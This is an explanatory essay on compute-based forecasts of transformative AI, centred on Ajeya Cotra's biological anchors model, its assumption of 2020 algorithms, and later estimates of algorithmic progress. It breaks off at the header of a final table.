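# Algorithmic Progress and New Paradigms in Compute-Based AI Timeline Models

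## How a compute-requirement model turns a training cost into a date

A compute-based timeline model forecasts when developers could first build a very capable AI system. It compares the amount of computation needed to train the system with the amount that some company or government could afford. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report written at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Cotra estimated how much computation training would take from biological quantities, or "anchors", such as the computing speed of the human brain.

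Compute-requirement models measure compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, called its parameters, until the network performs well, and the compute for a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. The speed of a computer or a brain is measured in FLOP per second. The totals are so large that forecasters think in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Cotra's benchmark for a big training run was AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft. Training it took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million.

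### What the forecast dates

Open Philanthropy defines transformative AI (TAI) as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the Industrial Revolution. In Filan's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra quantified this as a tenfold increase in the growth rate, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of about every twenty-five. Estimating a training cost requires a more specific description of the software, so Cotra works with a *transformative model*, a single trained model that would have this effect if people ran many copies of it across the economy. The year when somebody could afford to train one serves as a proxy for the year of TAI.

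The proxy can give a date that is too late, because a collection of specialised models and hand-written programs might transform the economy before any single model could. It can also give a date that is too early, because developers might be able to afford the compute before they have suitable data and training environments.

Forecasters in the 1990s used a simpler method, asking when a computer as powerful as the brain would become cheap. Their answers tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra objected, in her conversation with Filan, that owning a computer able to run the brain's program does not give you the program. Somebody has to search for it, and her report is mostly an attempt to estimate the cost of that search.

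### The affordability comparison

In Cotra's model, TAI becomes affordable in year Y if

**2020 requirement ÷ algorithmic gain to Y ≤ FLOP per dollar in Y × largest training budget in Y**

The 2020 requirement is the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 architectures and algorithms. The algorithmic gain is the factor by which better methods have reduced that requirement since then. The right side is the compute that the richest interested buyer can buy. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists Cotra's assumptions for that side: spending on a training run is $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles about every two and a half years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP, while the price of compute halves every two and a half years.

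Suppose a training run requires 3 × 10^34 FLOP. In 2020 a dollar bought at best about 10^17 FLOP, so the run would have cost $3 × 10^17, roughly three thousand times annual world output. If the price of compute halves twelve times by 2050, a dollar will then buy 4 × 10^20 FLOP. A project with $500 billion to spend (1% of a $50 trillion economy) could buy 2 × 10^32 FLOP, still about 150 times too little. But if better methods have also cut the requirement a thousandfold, to 3 × 10^31 FLOP, the project could afford the run nearly seven times over.

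In this example, the fall in price contributes 3.6 orders of magnitude, better methods contribute 3, and the growth of the budget from $1 billion to $500 billion contributes 2.7. A factor of ten counts the same in the comparison whether it comes from cheaper chips, a larger budget or better methods.

Cotra gives the compute requirement as a probability distribution spanning about 22 orders of magnitude, while price and budget each follow a single best-guess path. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explained the last step in a comment on Cotra's post *Draft report on AI timelines*. Algorithmic progress lowers the whole distribution each year, and the probability that TAI is affordable in a given year is the share of the distribution below the compute available that year.

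### Six guesses at the 2020 requirement

Nobody has trained a transformative model, so forecasters have to estimate the compute requirement by analogy. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP per second. She reasons that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that each fires about once a second, and that each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. She uses this estimate to build six hypotheses about how much compute training would take, and weights each by how likely she thinks it is to describe the workable training run that needs the least compute.

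| Hypothesis | What it assumes | Median 2020 requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | Training costs about what one brain computes from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | A roughly brain-sized network learns from feedback that arrives within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome anchor | A model as fast as the brain has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
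| Medium-horizon neural network | The same kind of network needs hours or days of activity per piece of feedback | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | It needs weeks to decades per piece of feedback | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | Training costs about what all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%; the other 10% covers the possibility that the requirement exceeds all six.

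The lifetime figure starts with a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, which comes to 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplies this by 1,000, partly because current models need far more experience than people do. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text. For the evolution figure, Cotra assumes that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode, 10^4 FLOP per second, that 10^21 such creatures were alive at any one time, and that evolution took 10^16 seconds. Multiplying these gives 10^41 FLOP.

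Another adjustment raises the lifetime median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. If the compute used to train AlphaStar had been enough for a transformative model, some company would presumably have trained one by 2020. Cotra therefore rules out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and discounts those between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller discounts for higher requirements. This removes about 30% of the probability in the lifetime distribution and 10% in the short-horizon one, and barely changes the other distributions.

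The weights are a matter of judgement, and Cotra described choosing them to Filan as the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise". Equal weights gave her a similar median date, though quite different odds for the first five or ten years. (A 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, prints 15% for short horizons and 20% for long ones. Cotra's own text has them the other way round.)

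### The formula for the neural network hypotheses

Nearly two thirds of the weight sits on the three neural network hypotheses, which share one formula:

**Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

- F is the compute the model uses per *subjective second*, the time it takes to process as much material as a person handles in one second.
- H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds: how much experience the model needs before it gets one useful piece of feedback. Each such stretch counts as one data point.
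- P is the number of parameters.
- K and α are constants fitted to past training runs. Together, K × P^α gives the number of data points that a model of size P needs.

Cotra works through a small case, a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She sets F at 10^11, somewhere between a bee and a mouse, and P at 3 billion. A person takes hours to learn a game, so H is 3,600 seconds. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the model needs about 6.5 × 10^10 data points. Multiplying that by F and H gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $200 million at 2020 prices. (The printed calculation uses 10^11 for P, but the result only follows if P is 3 billion.) Given that cost, Cotra found it unsurprising that nobody had trained such a model.

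For a transformative model, Cotra centres F on 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain. She reasons that human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude less efficient than nature's, but that the model can skip some of what a brain does, which saves one order of magnitude. She puts P at around 3 × 10^14, based on the usual ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks. Model size enters the formula twice, because a larger model takes more compute to run and also needs more data. With α at 0.8, a model ten times bigger takes about 63 times as much compute to train.

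These central values imply about 6 × 10^30 FLOP for each second of horizon. The short band runs from 1 to 1,000 seconds with a median of 32 seconds, the medium band from 1,000 to a million seconds with a median of nearly nine hours, and the long band from a million to a billion seconds with a median of about a year. Multiplying the FLOP figure by each median horizon gives results between two and twenty times higher than the medians in the table, presumably because Cotra used full distributions in the formula rather than single values.

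Cotra was least sure about H, the horizon length. Feedback on a language model's guess at the next word is immediate. In StarCraft it may not come until the game ends ten minutes later, and it takes years to see whether an animal will reproduce. The case for long horizons starts from the claim that a transformative model must learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Standard training algorithms are far less efficient than that, so developers would have to train the model to be an efficient learner. Evolution did this once, with feedback that arrived only once per generation.

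Cotra counters that human overseers can reward steps whose benefits lie far in the future, much as adults praise a child for brushing its teeth. Models might also learn short pieces of reasoning and chain them together. And some skills matter less than they seem to. For example, OpenAI's Dota 2 system played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes in a twenty-minute game, because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

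A realistic task mixes skills of many lengths, and their average length, the effective horizon, is extremely sensitive to the mix. Suppose a fraction *q* of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of what remains to the next shortest, and so on up to skills that take 32 years. The effective horizon is then 15 minutes if *q* is 0.8 and 4.4 years if *q* is 0.2.

### The dates

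On Cotra's best guesses, the probability that someone could afford to train a transformative model reaches about 8% by 2030, a little under 50% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median year of 2052. She rounded this to 2050 for the arrival of TAI because she thought the reasons to expect it before the affordability date roughly cancel the reasons to expect it after. She considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible.

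Assumptions about compute prices and spending can move these dates by decades. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests. They expected the price of compute to halve only every 4.1 years and spending to double only every 8.4 years. Hadshar put their median answers into the model, kept Cotra's 2020 compute requirement, and got a median date of about 2090. Some of those answers were soon out of date. The forecasters had put the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 at $35 million, which was already too low by 2023.

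In 2022 Cotra instead moved her own median earlier, to 2040. By 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged a date in the 2050s no longer plausible and put current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. It attributed most of the error to the model's term for algorithmic progress.

### Two places for a better method

The algorithmic gain can go on either side of the comparison. Multiplying both sides by it changes the test to whether the 2020 requirement is at most the gain times FLOP per dollar times the budget. The product on the right is *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by the improvement in algorithms since a base year. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses this form in a successor to Cotra's model. If one FLOP with 2025 software does the work of ten with 2020 software, a forecaster gets the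 same date by dividing the requirement by ten or multiplying the supply by ten. According to figures in Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year.

The idea of effective compute predates both models. Hernandez and Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), estimated that the effective training compute available to the largest experiments rose 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. But as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains, effective compute is relative to a particular result, such as how well GPT-4 predicts text it has not seen. A method that cuts the compute needed for that result by a factor of ten may cut it by much more or much less for another.

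Methods that change what the training run has to contain pose a larger difficulty. Cotra expected researchers to get better at shortening horizons, and thought horizons of a few minutes were more plausible by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. Suppose one such technique moves a transformative task from the long-horizon row of the table to the medium-horizon row. The requirement drops from 10^38 to 3 × 10^34, a factor of about 3,000. A forecaster could count this as algorithmic gain, meaning that the same target takes less compute, or as a different requirement, and shift weight from one row to the other. Both methods give the same result for that single technique, but the forecasts differ because Cotra's algorithmic gain accumulates gradually up to a ceiling, whereas her weights on the rows are fixed at their 2020 values. Cotra noted that a more accurate model would raise the probability of short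 horizons over time. And if a method achieves something that the algorithms of 2020 could not have achieved with any amount of compute, there is no finite 2020 requirement for an algorithmic gain to reduce. The date therefore depends on which advances a forecaster counts as algorithmic gain and which as a change in the requirement, and the comparison provides no rule for deciding.

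## What "2020 architectures and algorithms" held fixed

Cotra measures algorithmic progress from 2020. Her compute requirement assumes "2020 architectures and algorithms". An architecture specifies how a neural network's layers connect and what each one computes, and the algorithms here are mainly the procedures that train it. Her definition is broader than the phrase suggests, because it includes methods that researchers could find with some additional time as well as those already published. The requirement therefore includes some discovery that is not counted as later algorithmic progress.

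### A date and a few years of work

The definition comes from Part 1 of the report, on conceptual foundations, where Cotra explains what she means by technical difficulty. In Part 3, she applies it by requiring that researchers could manage the task with about two to five years of trying. She gave Filan the same idea as a thought experiment in which a very large amount of compute suddenly becomes available today, and researchers have a few years to work out how to train a transformative model with it. The 2020 requirement is the smallest amount of compute with which they could succeed. Cotra also assumes that the researchers have whatever data and training environments they need, so only compute and know-how can limit them.

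The wording in Part 3 is looser. Cotra writes there that one reason the requirement might be higher than the long-horizon hypothesis predicts is that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, might get stuck. But she adds that any other technique researchers "could design in a few years of effort" would have to fail too. So the baseline includes an optimiser that nobody had in 2020 if a few years of work would have produced it.

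In footnote 21 of Part 3, Cotra counts a hypothesis as having worked out if researchers come up with any training run whose compute falls squarely within its range, whether or not the run looks like her sketch of the hypothesis.

Hadshar summarises the requirement more strictly, as the compute for a model that uses "machine learning architectures available in 2020". Suppose a lab invents a new architecture in 2022 that would let a transformative model be trained with 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Under Hadshar's wording, the 2020 requirement still depends only on the older designs, so the invention counts as algorithmic gain. Cotra's wording includes the new design because researchers needed only two years to find it, so the 2020 requirement was already at most 3 × 10^33 FLOP and the invention adds no gain.

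Nobody can check Cotra's version directly, because nobody in 2020 had 10^33 FLOP to experiment with. What researchers discovered by 2025 with the compute they had is at best a lower bound on what they would have found with that much. Cotra also dates TAI by when the compute becomes affordable, although her definition gives researchers several years to work out how to use it. They could do much of that work beforehand at smaller scale, so the delay between affordable compute and TAI may be short.

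### What researchers would still have to find

Cotra calls the long-horizon hypothesis her "naive default". It assumes a familiar kind of network, roughly the size of a brain, and no shortcut around slow feedback. Anyone who expects a lower requirement has to deny one of those assumptions, and Cotra gives a combined 65% to the four hypotheses that require less compute. An assumption can be false without a new invention. For example, skills that a model learns on short tasks might carry over to long ones, which would be an undiscovered fact about 2020 methods. The genome and lifetime hypotheses are harder to interpret as facts about 2020 methods.

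A model that fits the genome hypothesis would run at 10^16 FLOP per second with only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. Each parameter would have to take part in more than ten million operations a second. In the networks of 2020, each parameter took part in between 1 and 100 operations per input, and Cotra expects a transformative model to process at most about ten inputs a second. Nobody had an architecture close to the required ratio of operations to parameters. To build one, researchers would have to learn how the genome directs the growth of a brain and copy that mapping, or invent an equally good one without understanding the biology. Even then, gradient descent might not be able to search the resulting space of models.

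Cotra doubts that anyone could have done this quickly. Her test starts from the fact that mice have genomes about as large as ours. If genome size determined the cost of learning to learn, training a model to pick up new video games as fast as a person does would cost $2–3 million, rather than the $200 million she calculates for an ordinary network. Researchers had tried this kind of learning in various ways by 2020, but none had produced such a model. She keeps 10% on the hypothesis mostly because of another reading, in which the network is an ordinary one that requires no new architecture and the genome only indicates how many long-horizon examples it needs. Footnote 21 puts both readings under the same heading.

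The lifetime hypothesis could come true in two ways. A model much smaller than the brain might be enough, with feedback every few seconds, or researchers might train a brain-sized model on far less data than existing trends predict. Cotra specifies that the second would have to happen within about two to five years of effort. Evolution may give human babies a rough sense of what faces look like, how languages work and where one object ends and another begins, and researchers might need trial and error to build the same head start into a model. Cotra told Filan that the hypothesis would take "a real break from how machine learning works", and that there was not much time for one. The lack of time is a reason to doubt the hypothesis only if its 5% probability is partly a forecast of what researchers will discover in the time available.

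*A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022) objects that even 10^41 FLOP, the evolution figure, is no use until somebody sets up the search. Nobody knows how to specify a space of architectures that a computer can search efficiently and that contains one able to scale to general intelligence. If the space is too narrow, it leaves out the right design, and if it is too wide, the search may never find it. A reader who replied to the review thought the dispute came down to priors, with the reviewer putting the chance of such an obstacle at around 50%, Cotra at 10%, and the reader at no more than 5%. I see no experiment in the literature of the time that could have settled it.

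### The 1980 test

Rohin Shah pointed out that any baseline that starts from biology has a problem, because the brain's computing speed is the same in every year. Someone who followed Cotra's steps in 1980 would have started from the same 10^15 FLOP per second and, unless some other number changed, would have ended with the same requirement. Comparing the 1980 and 2020 forecasts would then suggest that algorithms had made no progress in forty years.

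When Filan raised a similar worry, Cotra agreed that her argument was "kind of timeless". Apart from some progress in neuroscience, anyone could have estimated the brain's power her way at any time since about 1950. Her formula for training data uses recent measurements, but older theory already suggested that a model needs data roughly in proportion to its size. If the older rule is taken to be one data point per parameter, her central model needs 3 × 10^14 data points. Her fitted formula gives about 6.5 × 10^14, only about twice as many, so the recent measurements do little to make the estimate specific to 2020.

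Cotra worked through this problem herself. A forecaster in 1960 might have centred the estimate where she did, at the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP, and would then have expected better algorithms to cut the compute needed for training by a factor of ten to a thousand by 2020. That forecaster would predict a 2020 requirement of between 3 × 10^31 and 3 × 10^33 FLOP, but a forecaster who starts afresh in 2020 gets 3 × 10^34 again. At least one of them is wrong, and repeating the exercise every decade would cancel the progress predicted the decade before.

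### One order of magnitude above the brain

Letting the conversion factor between brain and machine depend on the date solves this problem. Cotra scales up the brain's speed by a factor of ten, which is her value for 2020. This factor combines a penalty for human design with a reduction for what the model can skip.

The penalty comes from comparing human artefacts with natural ones. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the report, briefly surveyed such pairs and, according to Cotra, found human artefacts about one to three orders of magnitude worse on energy consumption and three to five worse on the cost of manufacture. Her examples for Filan included the eye, which has more megapixels than a camera, is smaller and takes fewer calories to make. Solar panels turn sunlight into energy more efficiently than leaves do but are far more expensive to produce. She likens running a model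 to energy consumption and training one to manufacture, which is one reason she raises the lifetime figure by three orders of magnitude but the model's running speed by only one.

She also compares models with animals. On her estimates, the models of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, and she saw nothing obviously inconsistent with that. She thought this check would reveal an error of ten orders of magnitude, because models should then have been either far less capable than fruit flies or as capable as primates. It could easily miss an error of one or two orders of magnitude.

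Artefact comparisons depend on their date, because a camera from 1960 looks worse beside an eye than a camera from 2020, but they may be too imprecise to show sixty years of algorithmic progress. Model size enters the training formula twice, so a tenfold to thousandfold fall in training compute corresponds to a fall of roughly 0.6 to 1.7 orders of magnitude in the conversion factor, if all the improvement comes through model size. The forecaster in 1960 should then have placed the model 1.6 to 2.7 orders of magnitude above the brain. Christiano's range for energy consumption alone is one to three orders of magnitude, which is wide enough to contain the whole sixty-year change. There is also no particular reason why learning algorithms should catch up with brains as fast as cameras catch up with eyes.

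Cotra did not make this correction to the median of the evolution hypothesis. She left it at 10^41 FLOP even though she thought researchers could improve on natural selection fairly easily, with smaller populations and less noisy tests of fitness. Someone applying the same method in 1980, with the same figures for nematodes, would also have arrived at 10^41 FLOP.

### A spread chosen from beliefs about progress

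Cotra's other remedy was to make the distributions wide. She told Filan that she made the distribution over model size, relative to the brain, wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction would leave it mostly overlapping its old position. She conceded that someone doing the exercise in 2010 could not have known whether the factor should be half an order of magnitude or a whole one.

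Cotra applies the same thinking to the lifetime distribution. She multiplies the compute of a human lifetime by a skewed distribution with a median of three orders of magnitude and a standard deviation of about five. She says she chose the standard deviation based on her beliefs about algorithmic progress. The evolution distribution has the same standard deviation, but its skew is reversed so that the long tail covers training runs that need less compute.

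If better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three years, as she assumes for the years after 2020, a decade moves it by between 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude. Two normal distributions with centres that far apart and a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude share about 90% of their area. This wide spread makes a ten-year error in the baseline less damaging, but it does not correct the centre. Forecasters in 1960 and 2020 could both use very wide distributions and still centre them on the same value.

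The choice may also lead Cotra to count progress twice, since a belief about progress sets the width of the distribution and the yearly decline then moves the whole distribution down. Whether it does depends on what the width represents. If the width represents only uncertainty about how good the methods of 2020 were, she counts nothing twice, because she can be unsure of that by five orders of magnitude and still expect the methods to improve. But if the low end of the distribution partly represents the chance that researchers soon find something much better, then both the width and the yearly decline allow for a discovery made in 2023. Her explanation to Filan fits the first reading better, because she described the width as a way to absorb fuzziness about the date.

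The allowance of two to five years is harder to defend because it overlaps with the yearly decline, which also starts in 2020. At her halving times, ordinary progress over two to five years reduces the requirement by a factor of between 1.6 and 5.7, which is small in a distribution spanning 22 orders of magnitude. The overlap could be much larger for a major discovery. Going from the long-horizon median to the genome median, for instance, lowers the requirement by about 4.5 orders of magnitude, and a forecaster who includes an architecture of that kind in the baseline should not count it again as later progress.

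### Roodman's two levels of training

Cotra's colleague Roodman (2021), in *Comments on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, suggested a way to bring the search for methods into the calculation. He objected that Cotra averages the six hypotheses even though they contradict one another. He preferred to treat them as uncertain measurements of one quantity, which a Bayesian would combine by multiplying the probability distributions point by point and rescaling the result. If two equally wide bell curves are centred on the lifetime median of 10^28 FLOP and evolution's 10^41, their average has two humps, but their product has a single hump at about 3 × 10^34, where both original curves may be low.

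Roodman acknowledged that this looks odd, and he was more interested in pushing forecasters to reconcile the frameworks than in the multiplication. Multiplying does not suit Cotra's model, because her hypotheses are competing answers to the question of the least compute a workable training run would need, and at most one of them is right.

Roodman's reconciliation is more useful for the baseline. He models training at two levels. At the inner level, a single network adjusts its parameters, much as an animal learns while it grows up. The outer level adjusts the hyperparameters, the design choices that stay fixed during a training run. Evolution does this in nature, and researchers do it in AI when they explore possible designs. Each step the researchers take can require a whole inner training run.

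Cotra's requirement covers the compute for one training run and assumes that a few years of effort would produce the design, without counting any compute for finding it. On Roodman's account, finding the design takes compute too, and "2020 architectures and algorithms" marks how far researchers had got in that outer search. Cotra's anchors give a rough idea of how much compute the search could take. They put one human lifetime at 10^24 FLOP and evolution at 10^41, so evolution used as much compute as 10^17 human lifetimes. A baseline that included the search would need an estimate of how much of evolution's search researchers had already done by 2020, and how much of the rest they could skip.

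## Improvement within existing methods as a falling cost

In Part 4 of her report, Cotra forecasts how fast the compute requirement falls after 2020. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, she distinguishes "relatively incremental and steady progress from iteratively improving architectures and learning algorithms" from "breakthrough" progress, which takes the difficulty of training a transformative model from "astronomically large" or "impossible" down to "broadly feasible". She models only incremental progress as a yearly fall in the compute requirement. She allows for breakthroughs in the 2020 requirement and in the 10% of probability outside her six hypotheses.

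She describes incremental progress by how the work proceeds and a breakthrough by what it achieves, so one piece of progress can fit both descriptions. Solvers for mixed-integer programs, optimisation problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, are an example. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison of solvers from about 2001 and 2020 in which better algorithms alone gave a fiftyfold speedup. Over the same two decades, 62% of the problems in a recent benchmark went from taking more than 24 hours to taking 104 seconds on average. For anyone who allowed a day per problem, most of the benchmark would have gone from impossible to easy, although the progress came from a long run of software releases.

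Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of her model.

### The evidence available in 2020

Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, in which Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute later methods needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the wave of interest in deep learning. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained about a dozen later architectures, mostly from public code, and counted the FLOP each used to reach that accuracy. The most efficient, EfficientNet from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The trend across successive record-holders was for the required compute to halve every 16 months.

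The five record-holders after AlexNet saved compute in different ways. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes through the training data, but each pass used more than twice as much compute, so the net saving was 4.3-fold. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes, and each used half as much compute. Hernandez and Brown credit the gains to sparser connections, shortcuts between layers, normalisation of the signals inside the network, automated search over designs, and networks of a more suitable size. All of these changes modify a standard image network trained in the standard way, so they are good examples of what Cotra means by incremental.

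The figure of 44 depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet's developers trained it for 90 passes through the data, but it had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62. If they had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. A smoother schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of two to four. But the halving time changed little with a harder target, and was 17 months for the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger image network. It changed much more with the task. In machine translation, the compute needed for a fixed result fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months.

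Hernandez and Brown also reported a longer trend, from a set of 1,892 mixed-integer programs. With hardware held fixed, the time to solve them halved about every 13 months for 21 years. The benchmark's designer was chief executive of a company that sold solvers, so he had a reason to show fast progress. But the test stopped any search after 30,000 seconds, which understated the older solvers' times and made the measured trend slower.

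Cotra knew of only one other systematic attempt to measure algorithmic progress, Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which covers domains including chess, Go and physics simulation. Grace concluded that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware, mostly through small improvements that add up to a fairly smooth curve. Cotra did not examine the results in detail, because most of them predate the deep learning boom and are hard to convert into the compute needed for a fixed task. She relied on Paul Christiano, who thought the results were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

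Grace suggested treating her own figures as optimistic, because people notice and measure the problems where progress is fast. A later survey of more than 100 families of algorithms supports her warning. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, 30% to 43% of the families improved faster than hardware on problems of moderate size, while many others stagnated.

### Why Cotra slowed the rates

Cotra started with these halving times and lengthened them. ImageNet and the solver benchmarks have simple scores that large groups of researchers could work directly on improving. Nobody can do that for a transformative model, because nobody has trained one. The compute needed to train one can fall only through work on proxies, for instance if a change that reduces the compute needed to train language models also happens to reduce it for a transformative model.

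She also thought a transformative model might need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. The slowest of these can limit how fast the total cost falls. Suppose vision and motor control each account for half the cost, and that the cost of vision halves every year while that of motor control halves every four years. After eight years, the cost of vision has fallen 256-fold and that of motor control fourfold. The total has fallen only about eightfold, which is one halving every 2.7 years on average, and from then on almost all of it is motor control.

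Hernandez and Brown had given a reason to adjust in the opposite direction. Their method measures progress only after a system first reaches the target, so it leaves out whatever made the target reachable. No earlier system had matched AlexNet, and scaling one up to do so might have taken an enormous amount of compute. In Go, for example, they say that a scaled-up version of DQN, an early system for playing Atari games, could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to play as well. They therefore thought that their figure of 44 might strongly underestimate progress in image classification. Gains of this sort look like Cotra's breakthroughs, and her main evidence excludes them by design.

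Cotra acknowledged "massive room for judgment" about how far to slow the rates, and expected some readers to prefer faster ones.

### Halving times and caps

Cotra gives each hypothesis its own halving time and its own cap on the total reduction that better algorithms can achieve by 2100.

| Hypothesis | Halving time | Cap | Median requirement, 2020 to 2100 (FLOP) | Years to the cap at a constant rate |
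|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 3.5 years | 2 OOM | 10^28 to 10^26 | 23 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 2 OOM | 10^31 to 3 × 10^29 | 20 |
| Genome anchor | 3 years | 3 OOM | 3 × 10^33 to 3 × 10^30 | 30 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 3 OOM | 3 × 10^34 to 3 × 10^31 | 20 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 4 OOM | 10^38 to 10^34 | 27 |
| Evolution anchor | 2 years | 5 OOM | 10^41 to 10^36 | 33 |

(An OOM is an order of magnitude. The short-horizon figures do not quite match a cap of 2 OOM, presumably because of rounding.)

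The hypotheses that require more training compute generally have faster progress and higher caps on improvement, on the assumption that a harder problem leaves more to improve. Hernandez and Brown's data could not show where improvement stops. They measured a total gain of 1.6 orders of magnitude, less than the smallest cap in the table.

The medium-horizon hypothesis has the largest weight, so it is the most useful one to work through. It starts at 3 × 10^34 FLOP in 2020. Five halvings by 2030 bring it to about 10^33. Ten halvings by 2040 reduce it 1,024-fold, to 3 × 10^31, and that uses up the cap. For the remaining 60 years of the forecast, algorithms contribute nothing more, and only cheaper chips and bigger budgets can bring the training run closer. (Cotra's curves level off as they approach the cap, so they reach it later than this.)

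The cap therefore also limits what counts as algorithmic progress. Suppose that in 2045 researchers find a set of small refinements that cut the compute needed for the medium-horizon run by another factor of ten. These refinements fit Cotra's description of incremental progress, but they would exceed the cap in her model. To include them, a forecaster would have to raise the cap or shift probability to a hypothesis with a lower compute requirement, which would treat the refinements as evidence about the 2020 requirement. By contrast, a single new architecture that cut the requirement by a factor of 500 would fit under the cap, however radical its design.

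The caps also limit how far algorithmic progress can lower one hypothesis's compute requirement towards another's. After eighty years of better algorithms, the long-horizon run still requires 10^34 FLOP, only three times less than the medium-horizon run required in 2020. The medium-horizon run never requires as little compute as the short-horizon run did in 2020.

### What later measurements found

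Most estimates made after 2020 show faster progress than the ones Cotra used. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), by Erdil and Besiroglu, fitted a statistical model to image classifiers and found that better algorithms doubled effective compute about every nine months. The 95% interval ran from 3.6 to 25 months, which includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months.

Ho and colleagues brought the same approach to language models in 2024. They collected 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 whose developers or later testers had measured how well they predict text, either from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older collection. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and training data, with an extra term for the date:

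**Error = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β**

Effective parameters are the actual number of parameters multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the year of publication, and effective data is defined the same way. A and B are fitted constants, and the exponents α and β set how quickly the error falls as each quantity grows. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two growth rates. If effective parameters and effective data each double every 16 months, effective compute doubles every eight months.

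Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that best predicted held-out models gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. They could not tell from the data whether the gain came from better use of parameters or better use of data. Neither rate of improvement was statistically distinguishable from zero by itself, but the combined rate was.

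A halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold gain per year. Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, that trend implies a gain of about 22,000-fold, or 4.3 orders of magnitude. This is more than Cotra's cap on gains over eighty years for every hypothesis except evolution. But Ho and colleagues never saw a gain of even 10,000-fold between any two models in their data. When they looked directly at how much less compute later models needed to match three earlier ones, they found halving times of 6 to 15 months, depending on the model being matched.

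By 2026 the range of estimates had widened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a gain of roughly two- to sixfold a year, based on work from 2024. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three similar figures: the eight-month halving time, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and an estimate of threefold a year based on the falling prices of open models.

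Studies of newer models tend to find higher rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability scale and looks for models that match an earlier model's level with less compute. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, its main method gives a sixfold reduction in compute a year, with an interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025) uses capability scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each capability level, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. A weighted average of the slopes gives a reduction of about 60-fold a year, or a halving every two months, while the median slope gives 16-fold a year.

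Lines like these often rest on a handful of models. In an example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would give a yearly gain of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold. The statistical models usually assume that every lab has equally good methods at any given time, which Parker Whitfill has argued could substantially distort the estimated rates in either direction. The review puts the true rate at around tenfold a year once all training is counted, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and its author expects that guess to keep changing.

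| Estimate | Fixed target | Gain per year | Halving time | Time to use up a cap of 3 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
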